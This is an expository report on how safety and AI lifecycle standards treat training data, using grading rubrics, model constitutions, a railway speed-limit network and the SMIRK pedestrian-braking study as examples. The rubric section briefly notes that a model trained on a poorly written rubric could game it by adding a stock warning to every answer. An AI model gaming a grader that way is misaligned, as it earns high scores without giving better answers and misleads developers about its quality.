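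If a developer pays a chemist to write good answers to chemistry questions for post-training, those answers are data under ISO/IEC 5338, not acquired knowledge, even though they contain the chemist's expertise. The standard classes labelling as data acquisition, and writing a full answer is a longer form of labelling. The instructions that explain what makes an answer good are knowledge, because they guide the preparation of the data.

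MYCIN's user stated a general rule, and the program displayed its own version for approval. The chemist instead supplies particular answers, from which the model generalises during training. The developer cannot print that generalisation for the chemist to approve, so the chemist can only try the finished model on new questions, as MYCIN's experts did later in their cycle.

A grading rubric is much closer to a MYCIN rule. It lists the criteria for marking an answer, often with points. For a question about taking ibuprofen during pregnancy, a doctor might write:

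- warns that ibuprofen can harm the baby late in pregnancy: 5 points;
- advises asking a doctor or pharmacist: 2 points;
- recommends a dose without asking how far along the pregnancy is: minus 4 points.

An answer that gives the warning and also recommends a dose scores 1 out of 7. Another model can apply the rubric to thousands of answers, and the developer can use the scores to adjust the weights.

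The rubric is knowledge, because a person has located it, refined it and converted it into a form a machine can process. The scores are data. If the developer decides to release the model only when it averages at least 6 points on a fixed set of questions, that condition is a requirement.

MYCIN's difficulties are likely to recur with rubrics. A doctor who has not seen other rubrics may find it hard to say whether a warning deserves 5 points or 3. A doctor who does not know that training will push the model towards high scores may also write criteria that a poor answer can satisfy, such as one the model can meet by adding a standard warning to every answer.

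### Specifications and constitutions

Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents resemble requirements, but much of their content may be too general to check.

Such content fits in ISO/IEC 5338's clause on stakeholder needs. Identifying the people a system affects can yield a set of values, which the organisation should study and refine "to the extent they can become part of the system requirements". Under the standard, system requirements should be measurable. "The model should be honest" is therefore a value, and it becomes a requirement when someone makes it measurable, for example by specifying that the model must admit ignorance on at least 95 per cent of 1,000 test questions that it has no means of answering.

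The document is knowledge when it guides the staff who write training examples or the model that judges answers. It is also data if the developer trains the model on its text. These uses can interfere with one another because a model trained on the document may be able to recite it. Correct answers to questions about its content are therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave. Testing the wolf model on photographs from its own collection had the same weakness. Test cases from people who did not prepare the training examples would be better evidence.

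To trace how a developer used the published document, an outsider would also need to know which version the developer used for a particular model, at which step, and which passages the developer turned into tests.

### Filter topics and experiments on the data mix

A developer that wants to keep dangerous material out of a pretraining corpus needs a list of topics to remove. It might ask biologists which laboratory methods would make a pathogen more dangerous. Their answer is knowledge in the sense of clause 6.4.7, because it guides the selection of data. If the biologists also mark documents as dangerous so that engineers can train a filter, those documents are data. A limit on how many dangerous documents may remain in the corpus is a requirement.

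The list depends on judgements that are not visible in the finished corpus. Removing everything about viruses would also remove much of ordinary medicine, so someone has to decide what to exclude, and that decision may need to change as the science does. The clause's question about how recent the knowledge is therefore applies directly to the list.

There may often be no outside expert. *Knowledge Engineering* describes how early AI programmers could act as their own experts on games and puzzles and put what they knew straight into the code. An engineer who decides that pages with very short sentences are worthless does the same. That decision is still knowledge that shapes the corpus, but it can easily go unrecorded because there is no interview to write up.

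Developers can also obtain knowledge by experiment. Suppose a developer trains three small models on corpora containing 10, 20 and 30 per cent computer code. The model with 20 per cent does best on a set of tests, so the developer adopts that share for a model a hundred times larger. The test results are data in the everyday sense, but no model trains on them. The conclusion that 20 per cent works best is knowledge. The figure becomes a requirement for the large corpus, and the developer or an auditor can check that the corpus meets it by counting tokens.

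This knowledge depends on an assumption that the best data mix for a small model is also best for a large one. Counting tokens cannot test that assumption. ISO/IEC 5338 recommends documenting experiments, mainly to avoid repeating the work, but it does so under knowledge management, the process for reusing what an organisation already knows. A developer could satisfy that purpose with a table of results, without recording why anyone thought the results would hold at a larger scale.

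Clause 6.4.7 requires traceability but does not specify the contents of a record. To let someone outside the project reconstruct these decisions, the records would need to contain roughly the following:

| Item | Contents of a traceable record |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | Question and answer, author's qualifications, version of the instructions, reviewer's corrections, models trained on the answer |
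| Grading rubric | Author and source of each criterion, reasons for the points, model that applied the rubric, how often it agreed with human graders |
| Specification or constitution | Version used for each model, people consulted, step at which the developer used it, passages turned into tests |
| Filter topics | Experts consulted, dangers considered, topics rejected and why, date of last review, how engineers turned the list into a filter |
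| Data-mix experiments | Every mix tried, including failures, model sizes, versions of the data, tests used, the assumption about larger models, who made the decision |

Some of these records would be unsafe to publish. A detailed list of the methods that make a pathogen more dangerous could help the people the filter is meant to hinder. ISO/IEC 5392 includes both confidentiality and transparency among the concerns of knowledge engineering, where transparency means that knowledge and training data are available for inspection. A developer could reconcile the two by showing the full list of filter topics only to an authorized assessor, and publishing who wrote it and when they last reviewed it.

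## The closest equivalents of training data in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has no process for acquiring knowledge or engineering data, and none of its sixteen phases has data in its title. It is tempting to conclude that the standard does not cover training data at all. The argument would run like this:

1. IEC 61508 expects people to specify what a system must do and then to build something that does it.
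2. Training data is neither a specification in the usual sense nor a program that people wrote to meet one.
3. Therefore no phase of the standard covers training data.

The conclusion also depends on the false premise that IEC 61508 covers only specifications and the programs people write from them. The standard also has rules for configuration data, development tools and hazard analysis. But the argument is partly right, because none of those rules connects the content of a dataset with the behaviour of a model trained on it.

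Suppose a firm makes a unit that brakes a train when it exceeds the speed limit for the track. In one version, the unit looks up the limit in a table of 600 track sections. The entry for section 14, a curve with a radius of 500 metres, is 80 km/h. In the other, a small neural network with a few thousand weights estimates the limit from the radius, slope and condition of the track. The firm trained it on 20,000 examples, each pairing a description of some track with the limit an engineer had set there.

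### Configuration data in Annex G

*Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices*, an article from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, explains that software in IEC 61508 includes data as well as programs. The table of limits is therefore software, and so are the network's weights, since the running unit reads them in the same way.

The 20,000 examples are a harder case because they never leave the firm's own computers. However, Part 3 of IEC's 2025 draft covers software that a firm uses to develop a safety-related system. An assessor could argue that the examples are data, that data is software, and that the firm used them to develop the unit. This rather literal reading would bring the examples under requirements that suit programs much better.

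The most relevant text in the 2010 edition is Annex G of Part 3, on "data driven systems". The annex is informative, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers devices designed under IEC 61508 and then adapted to a particular place with data. Analog Devices gives the example of a railway system that works on any line once it has data on the track layout and the train's length and maximum speed.

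The annex sorts such systems by how much of their behaviour people can configure and how powerful the configuration language is. This gives six categories, G2 to G7, with more work required in the higher ones. Two of them cover systems that people configure with plain data:

- G2 is for devices with a few parameters. The firm specifies each data item, verifies that the right data is in the running system, validates all combinations of the data and prevents later changes.
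- G3 is for devices with many more options. The firm also checks the data for consistency and against rules, and validates that it matches reality, such as the actual track layout.

The table of 600 limits probably belongs in G3. The firm could require every limit to be a whole number between 10 and 300, reject two different limits for the same section, and send someone to compare the table with the line.

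Analog Devices also lists the failures that these checks should prevent. Most of them can occur in training examples too, but with different effects:

| Failure | In the table of limits | In the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Section 14 has a limit of −1, which a range check catches | A range check catches a −1, but one plausible wrong limit among 20,000 may have no visible effect |
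| Wrong unit | A limit in km/h goes into a system that expects miles per hour | One region's limits are in miles per hour, so the network learns lower limits for track like that region's |
| Missing data | Section 14 has no entry, and the unit can detect this and brake | No example has a radius below 300 metres, but the network still returns a number for one |
| Inconsistency | Two entries for section 14 differ, so at least one is wrong | Two engineers set different limits for similar curves, and both may have had good reasons |
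| Uncontrolled change | Someone alters one entry, which affects one section | Someone adds 50 examples, which after retraining may affect every section |
| Corruption in transfer | A checksum, a number computed from the file, no longer matches | The same checksum works equally well |

The checks on individual entries carry over fairly well to training data. The most serious difference is in missing data, because a gap in a table can trigger a safe response, whereas a network produces an output without any sign that its training data doesn't cover the case.

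### Tool classes

IEC 61508 also regulates offline support tools, which developers use to make or test a system but which do not run inside it. The 2010 edition has three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code or its data. A text editor is an example.
- T2 tools test or check the design or code. A fault in one can hide a defect but cannot create one.
- T3 tools produce output that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the executable code. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is the standard example.

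A program that trains a network would be a T3 tool, because it outputs the weights that the unit uses. Scripts that prepare the examples probably belong in T3 as well, since the definition includes indirect contributions. A script that reads speeds in miles per hour as km/h changes the weights, even though it does not produce them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, seems to be more lenient. The text, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), goes through the techniques in IEC 61508 one by one. Its entry on trusted or verified software states that verified software is relevant to running a model but not to collecting data, which is hard to defend for a script that converts units during data collection.

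For a T3 tool, the 2010 edition calls for evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. This evidence can come from successful past use, validation of the tool, or both. It is useful for the conversion script but much less useful for the training program, because training differs from compiling.

### Hazard analysis as knowledge acquisition

Knowledge acquisition has a closer equivalent in IEC 61508 than data engineering does. In the concept phase, the firm must become thoroughly familiar with the equipment, its control functions and its surroundings. Hazard and risk analysis then establishes what could go wrong and how serious it would be. One common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team reviews the design using guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". For the braking unit, the team might use "more" to ask what happens if the unit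 uses a limit above the true one. A driver on the team might add that fallen leaves make the rails slippery every autumn.

This closely resembles knowledge acquisition under clause 6.4.7 of ISO/IEC 5338. IEC 61508 is stricter about the next step, because the safety requirements have to follow from the hazards. If the team records the danger from leaves, someone must decide which measure deals with it.

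But a hazard team looks for ways the system could harm people, while a machine learning developer also needs to understand the data. Suppose engineers before 1990 used an older rule and set lower limits. A HAZOP on the braking unit might never reveal this, because the old limits were safe. The person choosing training examples still needs to know, because a network trained on limits set under both rules would learn a mixture of the two.

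### Data safety before machine learning

Railway and aviation engineers treated data as a source of danger long before they considered neural networks. EN 50128, the European railway software standard of 2011, has a clause on application data, which adapts a general signalling system to a particular line. The supplier must plan how this data will be prepared, then specify, verify and test the data much as if it were a program. EN 50716 replaced the standard in 2023. A draft amendment to EN 50716, *Railway Applications*, adds informative text on AI, but this mostly covers the use of AI to help write requirements, code and tests, and has much less on limits that a unit learns from examples.

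In aviation, DO-200B covers the processing of aeronautical data such as runway positions and obstacle heights. It applies to a chain of organisations, from the supplier of the data to the company that loads it into an aircraft. They agree on quality requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. DO-200B defines three assurance levels for the processing, based on how much harm an error could do.

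DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has rules for a "parameter data item", a set of data that influences a program's behaviour without changing its executable code. Engineers manage it as a separate configuration item and may verify it separately from the program under certain conditions. For instance, the program must handle every file that has the permitted structure, and engineers must be able to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

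The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an association of safety engineers and researchers, has published general guidance on data as distinct from software and hardware. In the foreword to an earlier edition, SCSC wrote that developers once used data to configure a system and then left it alone, but increasingly build systems that depend on data for their flexibility. The guidance lists past accidents with the data properties involved in each, and includes a questionnaire on how well a supplier manages its data. It also includes Data Safety Assurance Levels, which SCSC relates to safety integrity levels.

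So there is ample precedent for giving data its own requirements, its own levels of rigour and its own place in the supply chain. Most of it concerns data in which each item has a correct value that someone can find. A surveyor can measure an obstacle, and a track engineer can recalculate the limit for section 14. An engineer can check any one of the 20,000 training examples in the same way, but no measurement would show whether the 20,000 together are the right ones.

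### Training data as a specification

One way to fit training data into IEC 61508 is to treat it as the specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, partly supports this. It states that the selection of training data, together with the loss function, replaces a formal specification of the system's behaviour.

The comparison holds for omissions. Programmers will probably not allow for tunnels if the specification does not mention them, just as a network cannot learn about tunnels if none of its training examples come from one.

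It fails for the cases that lie between the examples. On a level curve with a radius of *r* metres, a limit of

*v* = 3.6√*r* km/h

keeps the sideways acceleration at 1 metre per second squared. The formula gives about 72 km/h for 400 metres, 80 km/h for 500 metres and 88 km/h for 600 metres. A specification can contain the formula and so settle every radius at once. Two examples, one at 400 metres and one at 600, leave section 14 open. A network that returned 72, 120 and 88 km/h for the three curves would match both examples perfectly and derail the train. More examples narrow the gaps but never state the rule.

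An example is also less binding than a requirement. A program that breaks one requirement fails verification, whereas developers expect a trained network to fit some of its training examples slightly imperfectly. A network that reproduced all of them might have memorised them, including any mistakes.

Requirements are also harder to trace when they are met through training data. In conventional software, an assessor can follow the requirement for handling frost from the hazard analysis to the code and then to a test. If the firm instead adds 50 examples of frosty track, nobody can identify the part of the network that handles frost. The technical report warns that such additions may disturb what the network learned about other risks, so engineers cannot verify each safety measure separately, as they usually can in conventional software.

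The firm could still write a specification as well. It could require that the limit never exceed 3.6√*r* km/h on a level curve and test the network at every whole-metre radius from 200 to 5,000 metres. The examples would then be a means of meeting the specification, and phase 9 of the safety lifecycle would apply much as before.

This is harder for tasks without a formula. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on a road, where it is unclear how anyone could define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. But it also points to standards for sensors that detect people, which divide the task into measurable parts, such as a requirement that a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance. The second premise of the opening argument is therefore too simple. Training data often replaces part of the specification, and how much it replaces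 depends on how much of the task people can write down.

### Training data as source code

Another comparison treats the training data as source code and training as compilation. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made it well known in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. On this view, the developers of the speed network program it by choosing examples, and the training program turns those examples into weights that nobody edits by hand.

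Programmers recompile and retest a program after changing its source code, and the firm should likewise treat a retrained network as a new version and record it as one. The standard's tool classes also fit, since the training program has the same place in the process as the compiler.

Training is hard to compare to compiling because a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code. A programming language has rules for what each statement does, and a compiler is faulty if the machine instructions do something else. Engineers can therefore test a compiler on small programs whose correct results they know. No equivalent rules determine which network should result from 20,000 examples. A training program is usually specified to lower the loss, and it can do that while producing a dangerous network.

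Suppose the loss is the average of the squared errors, and the network is wrong by 1 km/h on 19,999 examples and by 40 km/h on the last one, which is section 14. The loss is

(19,999 × 1² + 40²) / 20,000 ≈ 1.08

If the network had been wrong by only 1 km/h on section 14 as well, the loss would have been 1. The firm might well accept either loss, although with the larger error on section 14 the train enters a curve meant for 80 km/h at 120. Tool validation would find no fault in the training program, because it did what its developers specified. The problem is that they specified a low average error, which is a poor description of a safe unit.

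A programmer can also alter the entry for section 14 without changing the rest of the table, whereas adding training examples can shift the limits everywhere. Even with the same examples, training from different random starting weights normally gives a somewhat different network.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also compares a model without its parameters (its weights, in a neural network) to a compiler or a basic software library, because such a model contains little knowledge of the application's purpose. Engineers can often develop and check that part under the existing standards. The knowledge relevant to safety is mostly in the parameters, and the report describes those of complex models such as neural networks as too complex to understand, analyse and verify. For the speed network, the program that multiplies and adds the numbers can therefore meet IEC 61508 in the ordinary way, but this proves very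 little about the limit for section 14.

### Training data as configuration data

Configuration data seems the most promising of the three comparisons, because Annex G and the railway and aviation standards already deal with it. But the weights are the part of the network that resembles configuration data, since the firm loads them into a general program much as it loads the table of limits. The training examples are one step further back, like the survey notes someone used to fill in the table.

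This hardly matters for version control, because the firm can identify a file, store its checksum, approve it and prevent later changes whether the file holds weights or examples. ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends configuration control of data, including its provenance, access rights and quality metrics, throughout the model's life. It gives Annex C of ISO 26262-6, which covers configuration and calibration data in road vehicles, as a pattern to follow.

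This kind of verification works poorly for a neural network's weights. An engineer can check the entry "80" for section 14 against the line, but a weight of 0.37 has no meaning apart from the thousands of others. Checking that every weight lies within a certain range would detect a damaged file but not a badly trained network. DO-178C allows a file to be verified separately only if engineers can verify all the behaviour resulting from it, which would be very hard to do for weights. The firm would have to verify the weights and the program together, as a single piece of software.

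The weights also do more than Annex G allows in its simplest category. In a G2 device, data can select among built-in behaviours but cannot define a new one. Training, however, defines the whole relation between the track and the limit. By that measure, the weights are closer to a program than to a list of settings, even though they are stored as numbers.

Survey notes are a fair model for the training examples, so an assessor might ask who recorded each example, by what method and with what checks. The assessor of a table can also compare its final entries with the track. A network has no such entries, so its assessor has to rely more heavily on the examples and on testing, and neither is a complete check.

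### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds

ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts that existing standards do not deal adequately with learned functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, and it describes methods that developers might use. It sorts AI technology into three classes, which are the origin of those in the draft third edition of IEC 61508:

- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
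- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
- Class III technology cannot meet them, and no known methods fill the gap.

Learning from data does not by itself put a system in Class II. Suppose the firm assumes *v* = *k*√*r* and uses its examples only to find *k*. If *k* turns out to be 3.6, an engineer can compare it with the physics and approve the formula. Under the report, the system could then be in Class I, because people have turned what the program learned into ordinary engineering knowledge. The neural network would be in Class II at best.

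The report also grades how the system uses the technology. At level A, the technology is part of the safety-related system, as when the network sets the limit at which the brakes come on. Level B covers use during development only. At level C, the technology is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. For example, the network might advise the driver while the table controls the brakes, so bad advice would make the brakes come on more often. At level D, the developers have separated the technology so well that it has no effect on the safety function.

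This grading lets the firm avoid most of the problem. If the table can always override the network, the safety case depends mainly on 600 entries that people can check, and much less on the 20,000 examples.

Where the network does make the decision, the report links the data to the hazard analysis through four questions. The first concerns both training and test data, and the others concern test data:

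1. Does the data include every relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, such as a tight curve with worn rails?
2. For each risk, does it cover all reasonable variations of the situation, such as worn rails in rain, in frost and on a slope?
3. Is there enough data, and enough variety, for each of those situations?
4. Are the results stable across inputs that a person would regard as the same case, such as radii of 500 and 501 metres?

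Annex G lacks this connection, since it has the firm check whether each entry is correct rather than whether the collection is adequate for the identified dangers. Here, a reviewer can find a missing type of curve before training and treat it as a defect in the dataset. The report cautions, for all four questions, that even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

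The document adapts the safety lifecycle of IEC 61508 without adding a data phase, and one annex maps the processes of ISO/IEC 5338 onto IEC 61508. It describes an AI system in three steps, each with acceptance criteria: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from data and people, and producing outputs. A note explains that these steps are not a lifecycle and serve mainly to show that AI includes "another point of view (the data)". Data work would therefore take place within the existing phases, and a firm would have to decide for itself at what point in the project to check the dataset.

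### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion but will do little to change this. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 is due to close on 13 November.

The 2025 draft splits the old Annex G in two. The new Annex G covers systems configured by application data, including those programmed in a restricted language. Annex J covers data-driven systems, with separate headings for devices with minimal configurable parameters and devices with comprehensive configurability. Both annexes are still informative, and none of their headings mentions training or learning. Analog Devices expects the split to make the text clearer without significantly changing the requirements.

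The rules for tools change more. IEC lists new requirements for offline support tools in Annex H, which is normative, so a firm must follow it to conform. IEC also introduces new definitions of tool impact classes, TIC1 to TIC3, and of "tool error detection". The draft headings of Annex H cover how a firm uses a tool in its own project, how the supplier developed the tool and how much past use counts. A developer could apply all of this to a training program, but a faultless program can still produce a dangerous network.

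Another new term in the draft is "software lifecycle data", which IEC defines as all data produced during the software lifecycle. Examples that the firm recorded for the project seem to qualify. It is less clear whether the term includes limits that engineers set decades earlier for other purposes, because the firm collected those limits and did not produce them.

The committee decided to leave the details of AI to other documents. The 2010 edition lists AI as a technique for correcting faults during operation and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. The draft of Part 3 mentions AI only in its scope. The circulated version of that scope names Class III, which the scope of Part 1 does not provide for. This inconsistency may be a drafting error, since no known methods would allow a Class III system to comply. A note in Part 1 suggests a narrower role for the standard, stating that safety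 integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class.

Any binding rules on training data would therefore come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, which firms would have to follow for Class II. It is a technical specification, which, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, work on the specification's third part, a collection of worked examples, began on 26 February 2025. The examples cover the same three uses as ISO/IEC TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

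A frontier language model fits this scheme poorly. To answer the four questions about data, someone must identify the hazards of a particular use and compare the dataset with them, but a general-purpose model has no single use. If a railway used such a model to set speed limits, an assessor would have good reason to place it in Class III. The railway could still use the model at level D, provided that the brakes are controlled by a table that people can check.

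## What it means to verify a dataset

Clause 6.4.11 of ISO/IEC 5338 describes two ways to verify AI systems, by testing a model's behaviour and by reviewing code. A team could follow this guidance faithfully without looking at any training examples.

Engineers test behaviour by giving the model inputs for which they know the right outputs and measuring statistically how often it is right. The clause includes advice about where the test data should come from, but no check on the data itself. In the text reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, code review covers training scripts and data preparation programs, but is of little use for a trained model's weights.

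Under the clause's broader general wording, verification should find anomalies in "any information item", and another clause counts datasets as information that an organisation should manage. An assessor could therefore argue that verification already covers training data, but would find no guidance on how to verify it.

Two other clauses cover checks on training data. The data engineering clause includes data quality analysis. Clause 6.3.8, on quality assurance, treats data for machine learning as a product to evaluate, along with the procedures for collecting, selecting, generating and changing it. It recommends including characteristics specific to AI systems in the evaluation, such as transparency, fairness, accountability and robustness. Some of these are hard to apply to datasets; it is hard to say, for example, what would make a collection of photographs robust.

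Neither clause requires the organisation to write down what the dataset must be like before checking it. Clause 6.4.3, on system requirements, comes closer. In its example, a model must tell cats from dogs in 90 per cent of photographs taken in daytime with the whole animal visible. Engineers can infer that the test photographs must show whole animals in daylight, and that the training photographs should include plenty of these. The clause doesn't state these requirements for the photographs, although it does mention fairness requirements for data.

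The step matters because ISO/IEC 5259-1 defines data as having quality if it meets "the organization's data requirements for a specified context", in the wording reproduced in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025). So nobody can measure the quality of a dataset that has no requirements. Part 2 also lists tests of data quality separately from tests of models.

### Data requirements in AMLAS

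The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method for deriving data requirements from hazards. At each stage, developers assemble part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The method is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and for models that finish learning before they go into use.

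Data management is the third stage. Developers write data requirements of four kinds:

- **Relevance** is how closely the data must match the conditions of use. Images for a car's camera should come from a similar height and angle, which rules out aerial photographs.
- **Completeness** is how fully the data must cover the ways in which those conditions vary. For a car that drives at any hour, this might mean images in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under street lamps.
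- **Accuracy** is how close labels and measurements must be to the truth. If a detector must place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres, labellers need a rule about which part of the body marks the position.
- **Balance** is how the examples should be distributed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6 per cent).

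Developers must also justify the requirements by explaining why data that meets them would make it possible to train a safe model. They then check the data and document any shortfall. Hawkins and colleagues call this check "data validation", but as the lifecycle standards use the terms, it is verification, because it compares the data with written requirements. Justifying the requirements is closer to validation, because it concerns whether they were the right ones.

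Completeness quickly leads to large numbers. In one of the York examples, a model sorts road signs into 43 types. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations. A program can count the images for each and report, for instance, that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. One more condition with five values would raise the total to 84,280. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, so developers have to explain why the gaps are acceptable.

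### From hazard to data requirement

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, the network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They deliberately limited its operating conditions to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

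The developers identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which can also be fatal and which the driver has no chance to counteract. The path from a missed pedestrian to a check on the data looks like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
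| Model requirement | Recognise pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away, with an accuracy of 93 per cent within 80 metres |
| Data requirement | Include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Check | Plot the distance of every pedestrian in the dataset |

At 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so the network needs to recognise people who occupy only a few pixels.

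SMIRK has 20 data requirements, and a table in the paper links them to the model requirements they support. A reviewer who finds a gap can use the table to see which safety need it affects. People from the partner organisations also reviewed the specifications, first individually and then together. Their review added two system requirements that the developers had missed: the network must recognise pedestrians of any size, and it must recognise them whatever their appearance.

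### Checking coverage and balance

The developers generated their images with scripts. For each of eight simulated people, they ran 616 scenarios:

- 280 in which the person crosses from the left (4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances);
- 280 in which the person crosses from the right;
- 28 in which the person moves towards the car (4 speeds × 7 positions across the road);
- 28 in which the person moves away from it.

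This gives 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians. The ten distances run from 10 to 100 metres, as required, and the developers' plot shows that the images cover this range.

The evidence is weaker for the requirement that the data include every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The scripts use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still and the fastest moves at 14.4 km/h. The paper treats the requirement as met because the boxes around the pedestrians vary in shape, which indicates varied arm and leg movements. This is reasonable evidence about poses, but it does not show that the data contains a stationary pedestrian, which the paper describes as a difficult case for some detection systems.

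A claim about the tests of the complete brake has a similar problem. The developers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of six appearances, five walking directions and four other conditions. They report that every pair of values occurs in at least one scenario. But six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them, so the 25 scenarios must miss at least five. One missing case is a child walking straight towards the car. Outsiders can find such gaps because the developers published their parameters, which many firms would not do.

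Balance is harder to check because the answer depends on what the data should resemble. The paper compares SMIRK's dataset with Swedish statistics on the population and on collisions between vehicles and pedestrians:

| Group | Population | Accidents | Deadly accidents | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men aged 20 or over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women aged 20 or over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

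The developers aimed for a distribution like that of deadly accidents, then raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. To match the distribution of all accidents instead, the dataset would have needed more than twice as many children. The written requirements state only that the data should ensure fairness in gender and age, so the same dataset could pass or fail depending on which distribution it is compared with. A checkable requirement would name the distribution and state how far the data may differ from it.

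The totals also do not show how the developers divided the images. Their training data includes two men and one woman, and the only child is in the data they reserved for the final test. They kept each simulated person in a single set because the images had so little variety. This made the sets more independent, but the training data alone does not satisfy the requirement to include every type of pedestrian.

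### Checking labels

A label in SMIRK is a box around the pedestrian. The box must contain the whole person and be at most 10 per cent wider or taller than the smallest box that does so. For a person 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, the largest acceptable box is 44 by 110.

The simulator records which pixels belong to each pedestrian, so the developers treated its labels as correct and examined only a sample by hand. They still found a questionable label, where a single pixel below a visible arm had probably made the box far too large. This fits ISO/IEC's definition of "ground truth" as the value attached to a labelled item, which need not match the real world.

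With real video, people would have to draw the boxes, and they make mistakes. SMIRK requires every pedestrian to be correctly labelled, which a firm could confirm only by checking every image. A limit of 1 per cent wrong labels is much easier to check. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the probability of finding no mistake among *n* images chosen at random is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in a random sample falls below 5 per cent once the sample reaches 299 images. A firm that checks 299 random images and finds no mistakes therefore has good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of its labels are wrong, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, it would need to check 2,995 images and find no mistakes.

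These numbers barely change with the size of the dataset, but they describe only the average error rate. Suppose 1 per cent of the images show children at dusk, and the labellers missed half of those children but made no other mistakes. A sample of 299 images would have a 22 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. The firm should therefore sample dangerous or difficult cases separately.

How labellers settle disagreements also affects the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three specialists labelled retinal images first by majority vote and then by resolving their disagreements, which is called adjudication. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. A data requirement may therefore need to specify how people decide on a label as well as how many wrong labels are acceptable.

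### Verifying data and testing a model

Verifying a dataset gives evidence about the dataset, but developers still have to test the model trained on it. Like ISO/IEC TR 5469, Hawkins and colleagues caution that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model.

Engineers from a company that had not helped to build SMIRK's network tested it on 208,884 new images. Within 80 metres, the network failed because it produced false detections at a rate of 0.21 per cent per image, above the limit of 0.1 per cent. When the testers added the second network to reject unfamiliar images, the system passed with the same data. The false detection rate fell to 0.015 per cent, and the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent, still below the limit of 7 per cent.

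Even a failed model test needs interpretation. Roughly half of the network's false detections within 80 metres were boxes that fitted a real child too loosely or too tightly, so braking would have been the right response.

A gap in the training data does not always cause a fault in the model. SMIRK's network was trained only on adults, yet the complete recognition system marked a simulated child correctly in 99.4 per cent of images within 80 metres. This is weak evidence about children in general, because all of the more than 50,000 images show the same child. Including a case in the training data does not ensure good performance either. The training scenarios included people entering and leaving the camera's view, but in the developers' own tests the network missed 22 per cent of pedestrians at the edge of the picture (169 of 778).

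Checking the data is still worthwhile because it can reveal faults that a model test would miss. If labellers never mark people in wheelchairs, the network may learn to ignore them, and a test that uses the same labellers' labels will count this as correct. Checking the data can also reveal the problem before the firm pays for training.

### Standards for aircraft, cars and the European market

Aircraft manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks such as perception in poor visibility. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such tasks as hard to solve by conventional engineering. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that developers have controlled how a model learns. The framework came from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, according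 to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*.

Under the data management objectives in EASA's guidance, an applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate and writes data quality requirements covering, for example, the data's origin, labels and completeness, and the independence of the test data. The applicant then verifies the data against those requirements, which fills the gap in ISO/IEC 5338. EASA has also managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways to comply with learning assurance.

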